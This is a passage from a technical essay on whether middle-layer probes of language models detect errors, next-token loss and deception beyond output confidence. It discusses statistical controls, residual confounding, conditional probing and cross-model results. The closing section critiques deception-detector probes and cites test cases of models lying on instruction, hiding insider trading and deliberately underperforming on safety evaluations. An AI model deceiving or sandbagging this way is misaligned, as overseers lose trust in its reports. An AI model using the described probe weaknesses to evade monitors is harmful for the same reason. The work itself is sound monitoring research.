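With only ten shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.09, but the real score is about 15 standard deviations above the shuffled average. Together, the tests make it very unlikely that the procedure could produce a score like 0.29 if the activations held no information about the loss. But they can't reveal a missing control such as entropy, because a probe that estimates entropy is using real information about the loss.

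Carmichael's Qwen 2.5 7B probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191 when he applied it to C4. The signal is therefore present in C4, but a probe trained on C4 didn't detect it. The same happened to some degree in six of the seven models he tried, and he suggests that web text makes the residual labels too noisy. A developer who trained only on web text might wrongly conclude that a model had no signal beyond confidence.

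### What next-token loss leaves out

Carmichael calls what remains of the probe's score after removing output confidence "decision quality", but defines it as loss on the next token and makes no claim about truth or sound reasoning. Loss can be high when the model has made no error, as after "She named the cat", where many names are reasonable. It can also be very low when the model is wrong, for example when it repeats a popular myth word for word.

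The probes did badly on errors of the second kind, where the model confidently states a falsehood. Carmichael tested them on such errors in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In three models, the AUROCs were 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556.

The signal that remains after controlling for output confidence may also reflect difficulty. The GPT-2 probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.539 on Python code, almost twice its score on Wikipedia. Carmichael suggests that the probe detects structural difficulty, such as working out when a bracket should close. If so, it would be useful for predicting loss but would be poor evidence that the model recognises its own mistakes.

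Researchers can use the same control when the label is whether a whole answer is correct, by averaging confidence over the answer's tokens. Difficulty remains a problem there too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes a probe applied to the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on logic problems, before the model had stated any answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, while token confidence scored 0.515, so confidence can explain very little of the probe's success. But on a second set of problems, token confidence combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe.

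Comparing two answers to the same question removes question difficulty as a confound. In 73 such pairs from the second set, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which means much of this signal is also in the text.

### When subtracting confidence removes real signal

The calculation so far treats confidence as a confound. But the model may have an internal state that registers whether it knows the answer, and this state could affect both the output's confidence and the activations the probe reads. If so, holding confidence fixed would also hold much of that state fixed, and so remove part of what the probe was built to detect.

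In an invented example, the state of knowing correlates at 0.9 with confidence, 0.8 with the probe's score and 0.7 with correct answers, and nothing else connects the three. The probe's score then correlates at 0.56 with correctness and 0.72 with confidence, and confidence correlates at 0.63 with correctness. Controlling for confidence, the partial correlation between the probe's score and correctness is only 0.20, although the probe tracks the state of knowing closely. If confidence tracked that state perfectly, the partial correlation would be zero.

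The same correlations could also arise if the hidden cause is the model's output distribution and max-softmax measures it imperfectly. In that case, the probe would be picking up only confidence, and the remaining 0.20 would be the part of the confound that the control failed to remove. No amount of data on these three variables can therefore show which explanation is right.

Whether to subtract confidence therefore depends on what the probe is being used to find out. Subtraction is the right way to test whether the probe adds information to confidence, regardless of why the two are correlated, because it removes only what confidence already provides. It is the wrong way to test whether the model represents its own uncertainty, because a model could represent its uncertainty perfectly and also express it perfectly in its output. A probe that found this representation would score zero after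 the subtraction.

Carmichael describes half to three-quarters of what probes find as "output confidence in disguise". This is fair in the sense that this part is redundant for a monitor that already has output confidence, but that doesn't imply that it is spurious or that the model has no internal state behind it.

### How models produce a stated confidence

Interventions can show more than correlations about where confidence comes from. Several recent studies examine verbal confidence, the confidence a model states when asked. Researchers distinguish two accounts of it. On a first-order account, the signal that produces the answer also determines the confidence, so stated confidence is just a readout of the token probabilities. On a second-order account, the model evaluates its answer in a partly separate computation.

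In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence. The rating changed when they steered the activation at the line break immediately after the answer towards high or low confidence, but not when they steered one token later. Replacing the line-break activation with one from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

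A token's activation can't contain information from later tokens. The activation at the line break therefore held confidence information before the model had read the request for a rating. When the model later gives its rating, it seems to retrieve this information instead of working it out again. When the researchers stopped the position that produces the rating from attending to the question and answer, ratings changed no more often than in a control condition. With a short prompt, blocking that position's access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, roughly twice as many.

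The evidence also favours a second-order account. Steering the token just before the answer, which produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, didn't affect stated confidence. Six measures based on log-probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38.0%. Stated confidence was still a slightly worse predictor of correct answers than the answer's average log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

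In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether they were correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, log-probability did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.481), while stated confidence scored 0.737 and a probe on the line break scored 0.958. Because every answer in this comparison is wrong, these figures measure how well each signal predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well it predicts correctness.

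The probe could also weakly predict which wrong answers Gemma would replace with right ones. It scored 0.614, while the best combination of log-probability and stated confidence did no better than chance. These results suggest that the model has an evaluative state that token probabilities capture only in part. If so, subtracting log-probability from a probe's score would remove only part of that state's effect on the score, and subtracting stated confidence as well would remove more.

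Different measures of confidence are therefore not interchangeable. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two probes on Qwen2.5 7B, one to predict how often it answers a question correctly and the other to predict the confidence it states. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Their scores could still be correlated, because activations vary together along many directions. Even so, the result is a good reason to name the measure when reporting that a probe "controls for confidence".

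The prompt also affects how directions for confidence and accuracy align. When Qwen only rated its confidence, the two directions, built from contrasting examples, were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it also solved the problem in the same response, they were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

Stated confidence is usually a weak baseline. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027), linear probes on open models beat it by 0.05 to 0.15 AUROC across factual, mathematical and logical questions. Such a margin doesn't show that a probe provides information beyond the next-token distribution.

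### Dividing up the explained variance

A partial correlation attributes to confidence everything that confidence and the probe both explain. Other methods divide this shared part differently, and the choice of method can change the result a lot. In the first invented example, the probe's correlation with loss was 0.50, so it explains 25% of the variance in loss on its own. Uncertainty, with a correlation of 0.70, explains 49%. Together they explain only 50%, because uncertainty also explains most of what the probe explains. The probe's contribution is 25% if we count it before uncertainty and 1% if we count it after. Averaging over both orders gives 13%.

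Carmichael used this kind of averaging with four controls: max-softmax, entropy, token frequency, and how unusual the activation is. Together they account for about 67% of the raw signal. Depending on the order of the controls, the share due to max-softmax ranges from −2% to 26% and the share due to entropy from 5% to 36%, so the total is much more informative than the individual shares.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, divided the variance among five predictors of whether Llama 3.1 8B gets a sum right when it is written in words. Two were measures of output confidence and two were probes trained on sums written in digits. The fifth was based on a circuit, meaning the set of units that contribute most to the model's answers when the sums are in digits. It measures how much the same units contribute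 when the sum is in words.

| Language of the sum | Variance explained by the circuit | Variance explained by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The circuit measure matched or beat both probes, and it remained a significant predictor in all three languages alongside the other four. So the model's internals added information beyond output confidence here, although entropy was the stronger signal in Spanish and Italian. The probes were at some disadvantage because they had not been trained on sums written in words. The circuit measure needs no labels, but it needs a matched version of each problem with the plus and minus signs swapped, which would be hard to construct for ordinary conversations.

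A developer may care more about how much a probe improves a monitor than about shares of variance. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, gave a classifier everything available without the activations, including the prompt, the answer's text, token scores and agreement between repeated samples. They then added a probe's score and measured the rise in AUROC. In one task, the language model had to recall the catalogue identifiers of software weaknesses and attack techniques, and an error was an identifier that doesn't exist. In the other, it answered multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

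On the recall task, adding the probe raised the AUROC by 0.0016 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.0040 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.0289 and 0.0596, though Llama's fell to 0.0387 when the baseline also included the full text of the response. The probes alone scored higher on the recall task, even though they added less there. This is partly a ceiling effect, because the identifier alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983.

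### Errors that a model makes confidently

Confidence is least useful when the model is confidently wrong, so a monitor most needs another signal for these errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, where a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more responses to the same question and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original.

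They then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ (a set of science questions) and TriviaQA. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers.

| Method | SciQ, self-consistent | SciQ, other errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent | TriviaQA, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
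| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Semantic entropy is unlikely to detect self-consistent errors, since the sampled answers agree by definition. Across four models and both datasets, probes trained and tested on the same dataset also scored 0.06 to 0.14 lower on these errors, but they still beat the probability of the answer in all eight cases, by 0.16 to 0.37. An average over all errors can therefore hide both the probe's weakness on confident errors and the information it still adds there.

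Self-consistent errors are likely to make up a growing share of all errors. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, their number stayed about the same or rose slightly as models got larger, while other errors became much rarer.

A model can be confidently wrong even when it knows the right answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found questions that a model answered correctly every time when asked directly. They then asked the same questions in other harmless ways and recorded when the model got them wrong. Across their models and settings, 9% to 43% of cases were wrong answers given with high certainty despite this knowledge. A probe that detects only whether the model knows the answer would rate these cases as safe.

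Activations from a second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B made such errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B did. When they ran the first model's answers through a second model and combined probes on both, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ rose from 0.79 to 0.87. The second model can be small. For Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model alone scored 0.81, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen's own activations. So even where output confidence fails to identify errors, a probe's good score may depend little on information found only in the monitored model.

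## Testing whether a middle layer only repeats the final layer

Max-softmax and entropy each reduce the next-token distribution to a single number. The smallest GPT-2 computes that distribution from a final activation of 768 numbers, with a logit for each of about 50,000 tokens. A middle-layer probe can therefore pass every confidence control and still detect only what a predictor trained on the final layer would also detect.

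In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to vision-language models and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on only the "Yes" and "No" logits recovered mainly things that affect the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. Probes on more of the logits could also reliably identify the sphere's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned. Holding one or two numbers from the output fixed therefore leaves much of the output free to vary.

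The final layer can also contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct value in 73.9% of trials where the model had output a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance. So if a probe finds the right answer at layer 8 and the model then answers incorrectly, that isn't evidence that layer 8 holds information the final layer lacks.

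### How information can change between layers

Suppose a number $u$ in the activation at layer 8 is high when the next token will be hard to predict. If later layers don't change $u$, probes at layer 8 and at the final layer will both find it. If later layers instead remove $u$ from the residual stream by adding its negative, a monitor gains information by reading layer 8.

Layers after layer 8 can transform $u$ into a form that a simple probe can't read. For example, the final layer might hold two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that are each 1 or −1 and have the same sign exactly when $u$ is high. The pair $(a, b)$ determines $u$, but any weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ has an AUROC of 0.5 for distinguishing high from low $u$. A linear probe would score perfectly at layer 8 and at chance on the final layer, although no information about $u$ has been lost.

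Strictly speaking, a transformer hardly ever loses information about its prompt, because two different prompts almost never produce the same final activation. With unlimited computing power, an observer could work out the prompt from the final activation and rerun the model to get the layer 8 activations. When researchers say the final layer has dropped something, they mean that a particular kind of predictor, trained on a particular amount of data, couldn't recover it.

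A model could drop a useful signal in this practical sense because the final activation at a token only has to predict the next token, while middle layers also supply information to later tokens. Gemma's confidence in its trivia answers is a possible example. Kumaran and colleagues located it at the line break after the answer, and the model retrieves it only later. A comparison at a single token can therefore also miss information stored elsewhere. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) acknowledges that reading only the last token at two fixed layers can discard information that predicts the outcome.

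### The output-controlled residual

Carmichael tests for repetition by adding one more control to the confidence-controlled correlation:

1. *Save the final-layer activation* for every token, along with the activation at the middle layer.
2. *Train a small neural network* to predict the loss from the final-layer activation.
3. *Hold the network's prediction fixed.* The output-controlled residual, $r_{\text{OC}}$, is the rank partial correlation between the middle-layer probe's score and the loss, controlling for max-softmax, activation norm and the network's prediction.

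For the smallest GPT-2, the correlation at layer 8 falls from 0.288 to 0.140 with this extra control. It falls from 0.255 to 0.137 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.313 to 0.156 for Mistral 7B. Carmichael concludes that the middle layers carry information about the loss that the final-layer predictor doesn't recover.

The residual is less stable than the confidence-controlled correlation it is derived from. Carmichael measured the largest GPT-2 twice, with slightly different protocols and at layers 34 and 36. The confidence-controlled correlation barely changed (0.290 and 0.296), but the residual fell from 0.174 to 0.084. In the first set of measurements, the residual appeared to grow with model size, from 0.099 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.174 for the largest. In the second set, the residuals for the four sizes were 0.140, 0.127, 0.151 and 0.084, with no such trend.

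### What a noisy control leaves behind

A positive residual shows that the middle layer has extra information only if the network captures everything the final layer holds about the loss. If the network captures only part of it, the rest stays in the residual and looks like a contribution from the middle layer, a problem statisticians call residual confounding.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem of controlling for a noisy measure with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days and correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature brings the correlation to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt brings it only to 0.33, because the ratings are a noisy measure of temperature. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, ice cream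 sales still appeared to predict swimming pool deaths 92% of the time.

The size of the error depends on the control's reliability, which is the share of its variance that reflects the quantity it is supposed to measure. Suppose the probe correlates at $a$ with everything the final layer holds about the loss, and the loss correlates with it at $b$. If that is the only link between them, the probe and the loss correlate at $ab$, and a perfect control would bring this to zero. A control with reliability $\alpha$ and otherwise random errors leaves

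$$r = \frac{ab\,(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha a^2)(1-\alpha b^2)}}$$

A hypothetical probe correlates with loss at 0.42 and with confidence at 0.60, and loss and confidence correlate at 0.70. Since 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, the true partial correlation between the probe and loss, controlling for confidence, is zero. If confidence is measured with the conventional reliability of 0.8, however, the partial correlation formula gives 0.13. This is close to the residuals Carmichael reports for GPT-2 and Qwen, even though the hypothetical probe adds no information about loss beyond confidence. The formula would give 0.07 at a reliability of 0.9 and 0.23 at 0.6.

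More data doesn't help, because the error is a bias. Westfall and Yarkoni found that the rate of false positives rises with sample size. In one of their cases, with 30 observations, correlations of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.8, a test at the 5% level wrongly detected a contribution 7% of the time. With 30,000 observations, the rate was 25%, even though the correlations were only 0.2. Probing experiments on tokens usually resemble the second case. With 10,000 held-out tokens, the spurious 0.13 in the example would be about 13 standard errors from zero, so a narrow confidence interval around $r_{\text{OC}}$ doesn't rule out this error.

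### Whether under-correction explains the residuals

Carmichael's main defence is a test of the network's size. When he varied the width of the final-layer predictor for Qwen 2.5 7B from 64 to 512 units, the residual changed only from 0.129 to 0.130. If the small network had been too simple to extract the information in the final layer, a network eight times as wide should have extracted more.

This rules out width as the bottleneck, but a network can also fall short because it has too little data or a poorly suited training objective, and those limits apply at every width tested. His probe on the smallest Qwen model had already missed a signal because there was too little data.

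Other results in the paper suggest that the predictor misses some of the information in the final layer. The final activation determines the entropy of the next-token distribution, so a predictor that captured everything in the final layer should normally remove at least as much of the correlation as entropy does. For Qwen 2.5 7B, adding entropy to the standard controls left a correlation of 0.103, while adding the trained network left about 0.13. Pythia 410M shows the same pattern with a smaller gap, as entropy left 0.035 and the network left 0.043. In GPT-2, the network removed more of the correlation, leaving 0.140, while entropy left 0.211.

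A second defence is that the method gives values near zero for some models, such as −0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B. If noisy controls left a residual in every model, these models should have one too. However, the spurious part of the residual shrinks with the correlation that needs removing, which was only 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B before the controls were applied.

We can use the formula to predict the size of the residual, assuming that the middle layer adds nothing, that the network has a reliability of 0.6 in every model, and that $a$ and $b$ are equal. The table compares these predictions with Carmichael's measurements for nine training runs of Pythia. The last 1.4B run used a version of the training text with duplicates removed.

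| Pythia run | Layers, heads | Confidence-controlled correlation | Measured $r_{\text{OC}}$ | $r_{\text{OC}}$ from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6, 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12, 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 | 0.198 |
| 410M | 24, 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| 1B | 16, 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 | 0.115 |
| 1.4B | 24, 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 | 0.045 |
| 1.4B, no duplicates | 24, 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 | 0.043 |
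| 2.8B | 32, 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 | 0.095 |
| 6.9B | 32, 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| 12B | 36, 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 | 0.111 |

Assuming only noise gives a value within 0.03 of the measured one in seven of the nine runs. The same assumptions give 0.139 for the smallest GPT-2, where Carmichael measured 0.140. The residuals in the two 1.4B runs are lower than noise alone would produce, which shows that the network can sometimes absorb nearly all of the signal.

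I chose 0.6 for the network's reliability because it fits, and nobody has measured the real value, so this doesn't prove that the residuals are spurious. Middle layers that always held a fixed share of extra information would produce much the same numbers. The near-zero values don't distinguish between these explanations, and a mediocre control would leave a residual of about half the original correlation.

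Westfall and Yarkoni recommend models that explicitly include the control's reliability. With such a model, a researcher can also calculate how unreliable the control would have to be for the effect to vanish. For GPT-2, the effect would vanish at a reliability of about 0.6 under the assumptions above. A developer can roughly estimate the actual reliability by training the final-layer predictor on half the tokens and then on all of them. If the residual is still falling as the data grows, the control hasn't yet captured what the final layer holds.

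### Using the output distribution directly

Part of the control needs no training. Entropy, the gap between the two largest logits, and the probabilities of the top 50 tokens can be computed exactly from the output, so a learned predictor's errors don't affect them. Adding every logit helps little. The model computes its logits from the final activation with a fixed linear map, so they contain almost nothing that the activation lacks, and 50,000 logits are harder to fit than the activation's 768 values. An outside auditor may see fewer logits, since Fedzechkina and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces expose only the top 20.

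Entropy has a special place among these measures because it is the model's own estimate of its loss. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, asked when another predictor can improve on that estimate, including one that reads the model's internal activations. Take a model that gives an event a probability of $p$ when its true frequency is $p^*$. Its average loss differs from its own estimate, $H(p)$, by

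$$\text{average loss} - H(p) = (p^* - p)\,H'(p)$$

where $H'$ is the slope of the entropy function. Suppose the model says 0.7, but in the cases a probe flags, the event happens only 60% of the time. The model's estimate of its loss is 0.611 and the actual average is 0.696, so the probe can predict an extra loss of 0.085. If the event happened 70% of the time in those cases, the probe would have nothing to add.

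Gollakota and colleagues prove that, in general, a predictor can beat the model's estimate of its own loss only if it identifies a group of cases where the model's probabilities are miscalibrated. A middle-layer probe that truly improves on entropy therefore shows that the model could make better predictions from information it already has. Training tends to remove such errors, so a large residual would be surprising in a well-trained model, but small ones are quite possible because no model is perfectly calibrated on every group. The theorem is about squared error in predicting the loss, so a positive rank correlation after linear controls only hints at miscalibration.

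The argument is weaker for labels such as truth, which next-token loss doesn't measure. Even a perfectly calibrated model could repeat a popular myth while its middle layers contain signs that the myth is false.

### Adding the middle layer to a probe that has the final one

A more direct test is to give one probe both layers. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed this method to replace the usual subtraction of one probe's score from another's. If $M$ is the middle-layer activation and $F$ the final-layer one, the two measures are

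$$\text{subtraction} = \text{Perf}(M) - \text{Perf}(F)$$

$$\text{conditional} = \text{Perf}([F; M]) - \text{Perf}([F; 0])$$

Here $\text{Perf}$ is performance on held-out cases, $[F; M]$ is the two activations joined end to end, and the zeros replace the middle-layer activation. Suppose a label has 1 bit of uncertainty. A probe on the final layer reduces this to 0.6 bits, a probe on the middle layer to 0.7, and a probe on both to 0.5. The conditional measure gives +0.1, because the middle layer resolves some cases that the final layer doesn't. Subtraction gives −0.1, which wrongly suggests that the middle layer is useless.

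Hewitt and colleagues used a model's input embeddings as the baseline and measured what each later layer adds. In ELMo, subtraction made the second layer seem to hold clearly less information about parts of speech than the first (0.16 bits against 0.20). The conditional measure halved the difference (0.20 against 0.22). In RoBERTa, another early language model, subtraction suggested that this information faded in later layers. Most of the information that faded was already in the input embeddings, while the part that depended on context lasted much longer.

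This design is better than $r_{\text{OC}}$ for comparing a middle layer with the final one because the joint probe can use every number in the final activation to predict the label, whereas $r_{\text{OC}}$ reduces the final layer to a single prediction of the loss and controls only for that prediction. The design also works with any label, so a developer can apply it to wrong answers or deception as easily as to next-token loss.

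The gain still depends on the type of probe. In the example with $a$ and $b$, a linear probe on the final layer scores 0.5, and adding layer 8 raises it to 1.0, even though the final layer already determines the label. This is consistent with the measure used by Hewitt and colleagues, which they define as the information that a chosen family of probes can use. A developer who wants to know whether layer 8 holds information that the final layer lacks should repeat the test with a small neural network and include entropy among the inputs. If the gain disappears, the final layer already had the information, but in a form that was harder for a linear probe to use.

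Failing to decode something from the final layer is weak evidence that it is absent, even when the probe is a strong network. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* cites a study of 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, adding a vector to the activations steered the model's output even though three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, had failed to read the answer.

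Joining the layers also doubles the number of inputs, which makes overfitting more likely. With too little data, the joint probe can do worse than the final-layer probe alone even when the middle layer adds useful information. A suitable baseline is the same joint probe with the middle-layer activations shuffled among the cases, which keeps the number of inputs the same but makes the middle-layer inputs uninformative.

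Stronger controls are also more likely to subtract real signal, as can happen when controlling for output confidence. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, a guide for brain imaging, warns that removing many confounds at once can remove the signal of interest entirely. A gain of zero means a monitor can do without the middle layer, but the model may still represent its own errors in both layers.

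### How the result varies between models

Whatever the residuals mean, they and the confidence-controlled correlations differ widely between models. The Pythia models allow the cleanest comparison because their developers trained every size on the same text, with the same type of optimiser and for the same order of magnitude of steps. The three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the units that copy information between tokens) all have correlations of about 0.10. The other six have correlations from 0.21 to 0.38.

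Carmichael checked several explanations for this gap. Model size can't be the cause, because the 1B model lies between the two low-scoring models in size and has a correlation of 0.246. Removing duplicates from the training text changed almost nothing, so they aren't the cause either. No layer in the low-scoring models reached the range of the others. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the scores to 0.139 for the 410M model and 0.172 for the 1.4B model, still below that range.

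A permutation test compares the two low-scoring sizes with the other six. Of the 28 ways to choose two sizes out of eight, the actual pair gives the largest gap between groups, so the p-value is 1/28, or 0.036. That figure is right only if Carmichael chose this pair before seeing the results. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also share a configuration (32 layers and 32 heads), and low scores for that pair would have been just as striking. Allowing for either pair doubles the p-value to 0.07.

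The comparison also can't show which feature of the configuration matters. No Pythia model has 24 layers with a different number of heads, or 16 heads with a different number of layers. Deeper models and models with more heads have normal scores, so the correlation doesn't fall steadily with depth or head count. Separating the two effects would require training new models that vary only depth or only head count.

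The Llama models show a similar split at different configurations.

| Model | Layers, heads | Confidence-controlled correlation | $r_{\text{OC}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16, 32 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28, 24 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32, 32 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Mistral 7B | 32, 32 | 0.313 | 0.156 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and heads, and their activations have the same length, yet only Mistral has a clear signal. Architecture alone therefore doesn't determine the result, although the title of Carmichael's paper suggests it does. Something in the models' training must matter too, but we can't tell what from this comparison.

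### How the signal changes during training

Carmichael also followed two Pythia models through training, using checkpoints the developers had saved. Both have activations of 2,048 numbers. The table gives the confidence-controlled correlation, with $r_{\text{OC}}$ in parentheses.

| Training step | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 (0.079) | 0.297 (0.065) |
| 1,000 | 0.303 (0.099) | 0.314 (0.113) |
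| 16,000 | 0.134 (0.023) | 0.123 (0.019) |
| 32,000 | 0.252 (0.122) | 0.113 (0.011) |
| 64,000 | 0.257 (0.133) | 0.214 (0.092) |
| 128,000 | 0.206 (0.085) | 0.125 (0.013) |
| 143,000 | 0.246 (0.120) | 0.106 (0.003) |

Both models start with a clear signal, so the 1.4B configuration can produce one, but both lose most of it by step 16,000. The 1B model then recovers the signal, while the 1.4B model recovers it briefly and loses it again. The 1.4B model still ends up as the better language model, with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 18.4, against 20.6 for the 1B model. A developer who watched only the loss would have seen steady improvement and no sign that the probe was failing.

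According to Carmichael, training erases the signal in one configuration and preserves it in the other. The table supports the claim of erasure for the 1.4B model, but the classification depends on when training stops. Both models would have been classified as having no signal at step 16,000 and as having one at step 64,000. Probe runs varied by at most 0.017, far too little to explain these changes.

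Later fine-tuning seems to matter less. Carmichael compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions. Across five sizes of Qwen 2.5, the change in the confidence-controlled correlation ranged from −0.009 to 0.097. The correlation rose from 0.313 to 0.339 for Mistral 7B and stayed the same for Llama 3.2 1B. These models all had a signal before tuning, so the results don't show whether tuning could restore a missing one.

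Anyone who relies on a middle-layer probe should therefore repeat the comparison with the final layer for every model, and again after any further training. A good result for a smaller model in the same family isn't enough, as the Llama results show, and neither is one for a model with the same architecture or for an earlier checkpoint.

The comparison also has to use the label that the monitor will predict. By Carmichael's measure, Llama 3.1 8B has no usable signal about next-token loss on Wikipedia text. Yet on the same model, Tan and colleagues' probe detected self-consistent errors clearly better than the answer's probability did. They didn't compare the probe with the final layer, so some or all of its advantage may also be available from that layer. Still, a developer who had dropped the probe because of the Wikipedia result would have lost a useful detector.

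## Telling a known lie from a transcript that looks false

Researchers can label an answer as wrong with just an answer key, but to label it as a lie they also need to know what the model believes, because the same false sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. Most address this by deliberately eliciting lies. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. The dataset counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right.

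This rule gives clear labels, but every lie then comes with an instruction to deceive, so the text gives the label away. A probe trained on such data might detect lying, or it might track something else that comes with it:

- *The instruction.* A phrase such as "you are a deceptive person" stays in the context and can affect every later activation.
- *Falsehood as such.* The lies are false and the honest replies are true, so a probe could respond to false content even where the model is only repeating it.
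- *Role-play.* The model may be playing a character who lies, with no intention of fooling the person who wrote the prompt.
- *The topic of deception.* Transcripts that contain lies often also talk about secrets, cover stories or getting caught.

### Why the labels are hard to trust

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning an attempt to create a false belief in someone to achieve something. A model can also mislead by reflex. If developers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything, just as an opossum that plays dead probably isn't reasoning about its predator. To tell reflex from strategy, an experimenter has to vary what the audience seems to believe and see whether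 the model's behaviour changes.

Role-play also makes the labels ambiguous. One prompt in MASK, the honesty benchmark that Heidari and colleagues used, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing fiction. MASK would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt, but writing lines for a fictional character who lies isn't dishonest.

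A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. But with MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They infer that the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake.

Two workarounds reduce these problems without removing them. Researchers can target statements that the model believes to be false and ignore intent, but they still have to establish what the model believes. They can also take labels from the model's written reasoning, but this finds only the lies that the model plans in writing. Every lie in such a dataset comes with explicit talk of deceiving, so a probe could score well by detecting that talk.

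Even when the labels are right, a probe can learn a feature that only correlates with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes misclassified negated versions of their training statements (recounted in Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*). A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together, for instance, will reject "Paris is not in Japan" even though the statement is true.

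### What an instruction pair teaches a probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025. They gave a model the same true statement under two system prompts, one asking it to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They cut off the statement's last five tokens, leaving text like "The blue whale is the", and trained a logistic regression on the activations to tell which prompt the model had seen. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe scored above 0.96 AUROC on tests where a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. It also flagged some completely honest replies, and probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play.

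However, the reported detection rate was too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false-positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. They conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive, whatever the topic.

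The result doesn't require that explanation. The statement is the same in both classes, so their activations can differ only because of the prompt. The probe learns this difference, which shifts when the prompts change, whereas new facts affect both classes alike. The choice of instruction pair would therefore matter most even if the probe detected only the word "deceptive" earlier in the context. Noël's evaluation-awareness directions depended on their framing for the same reason.

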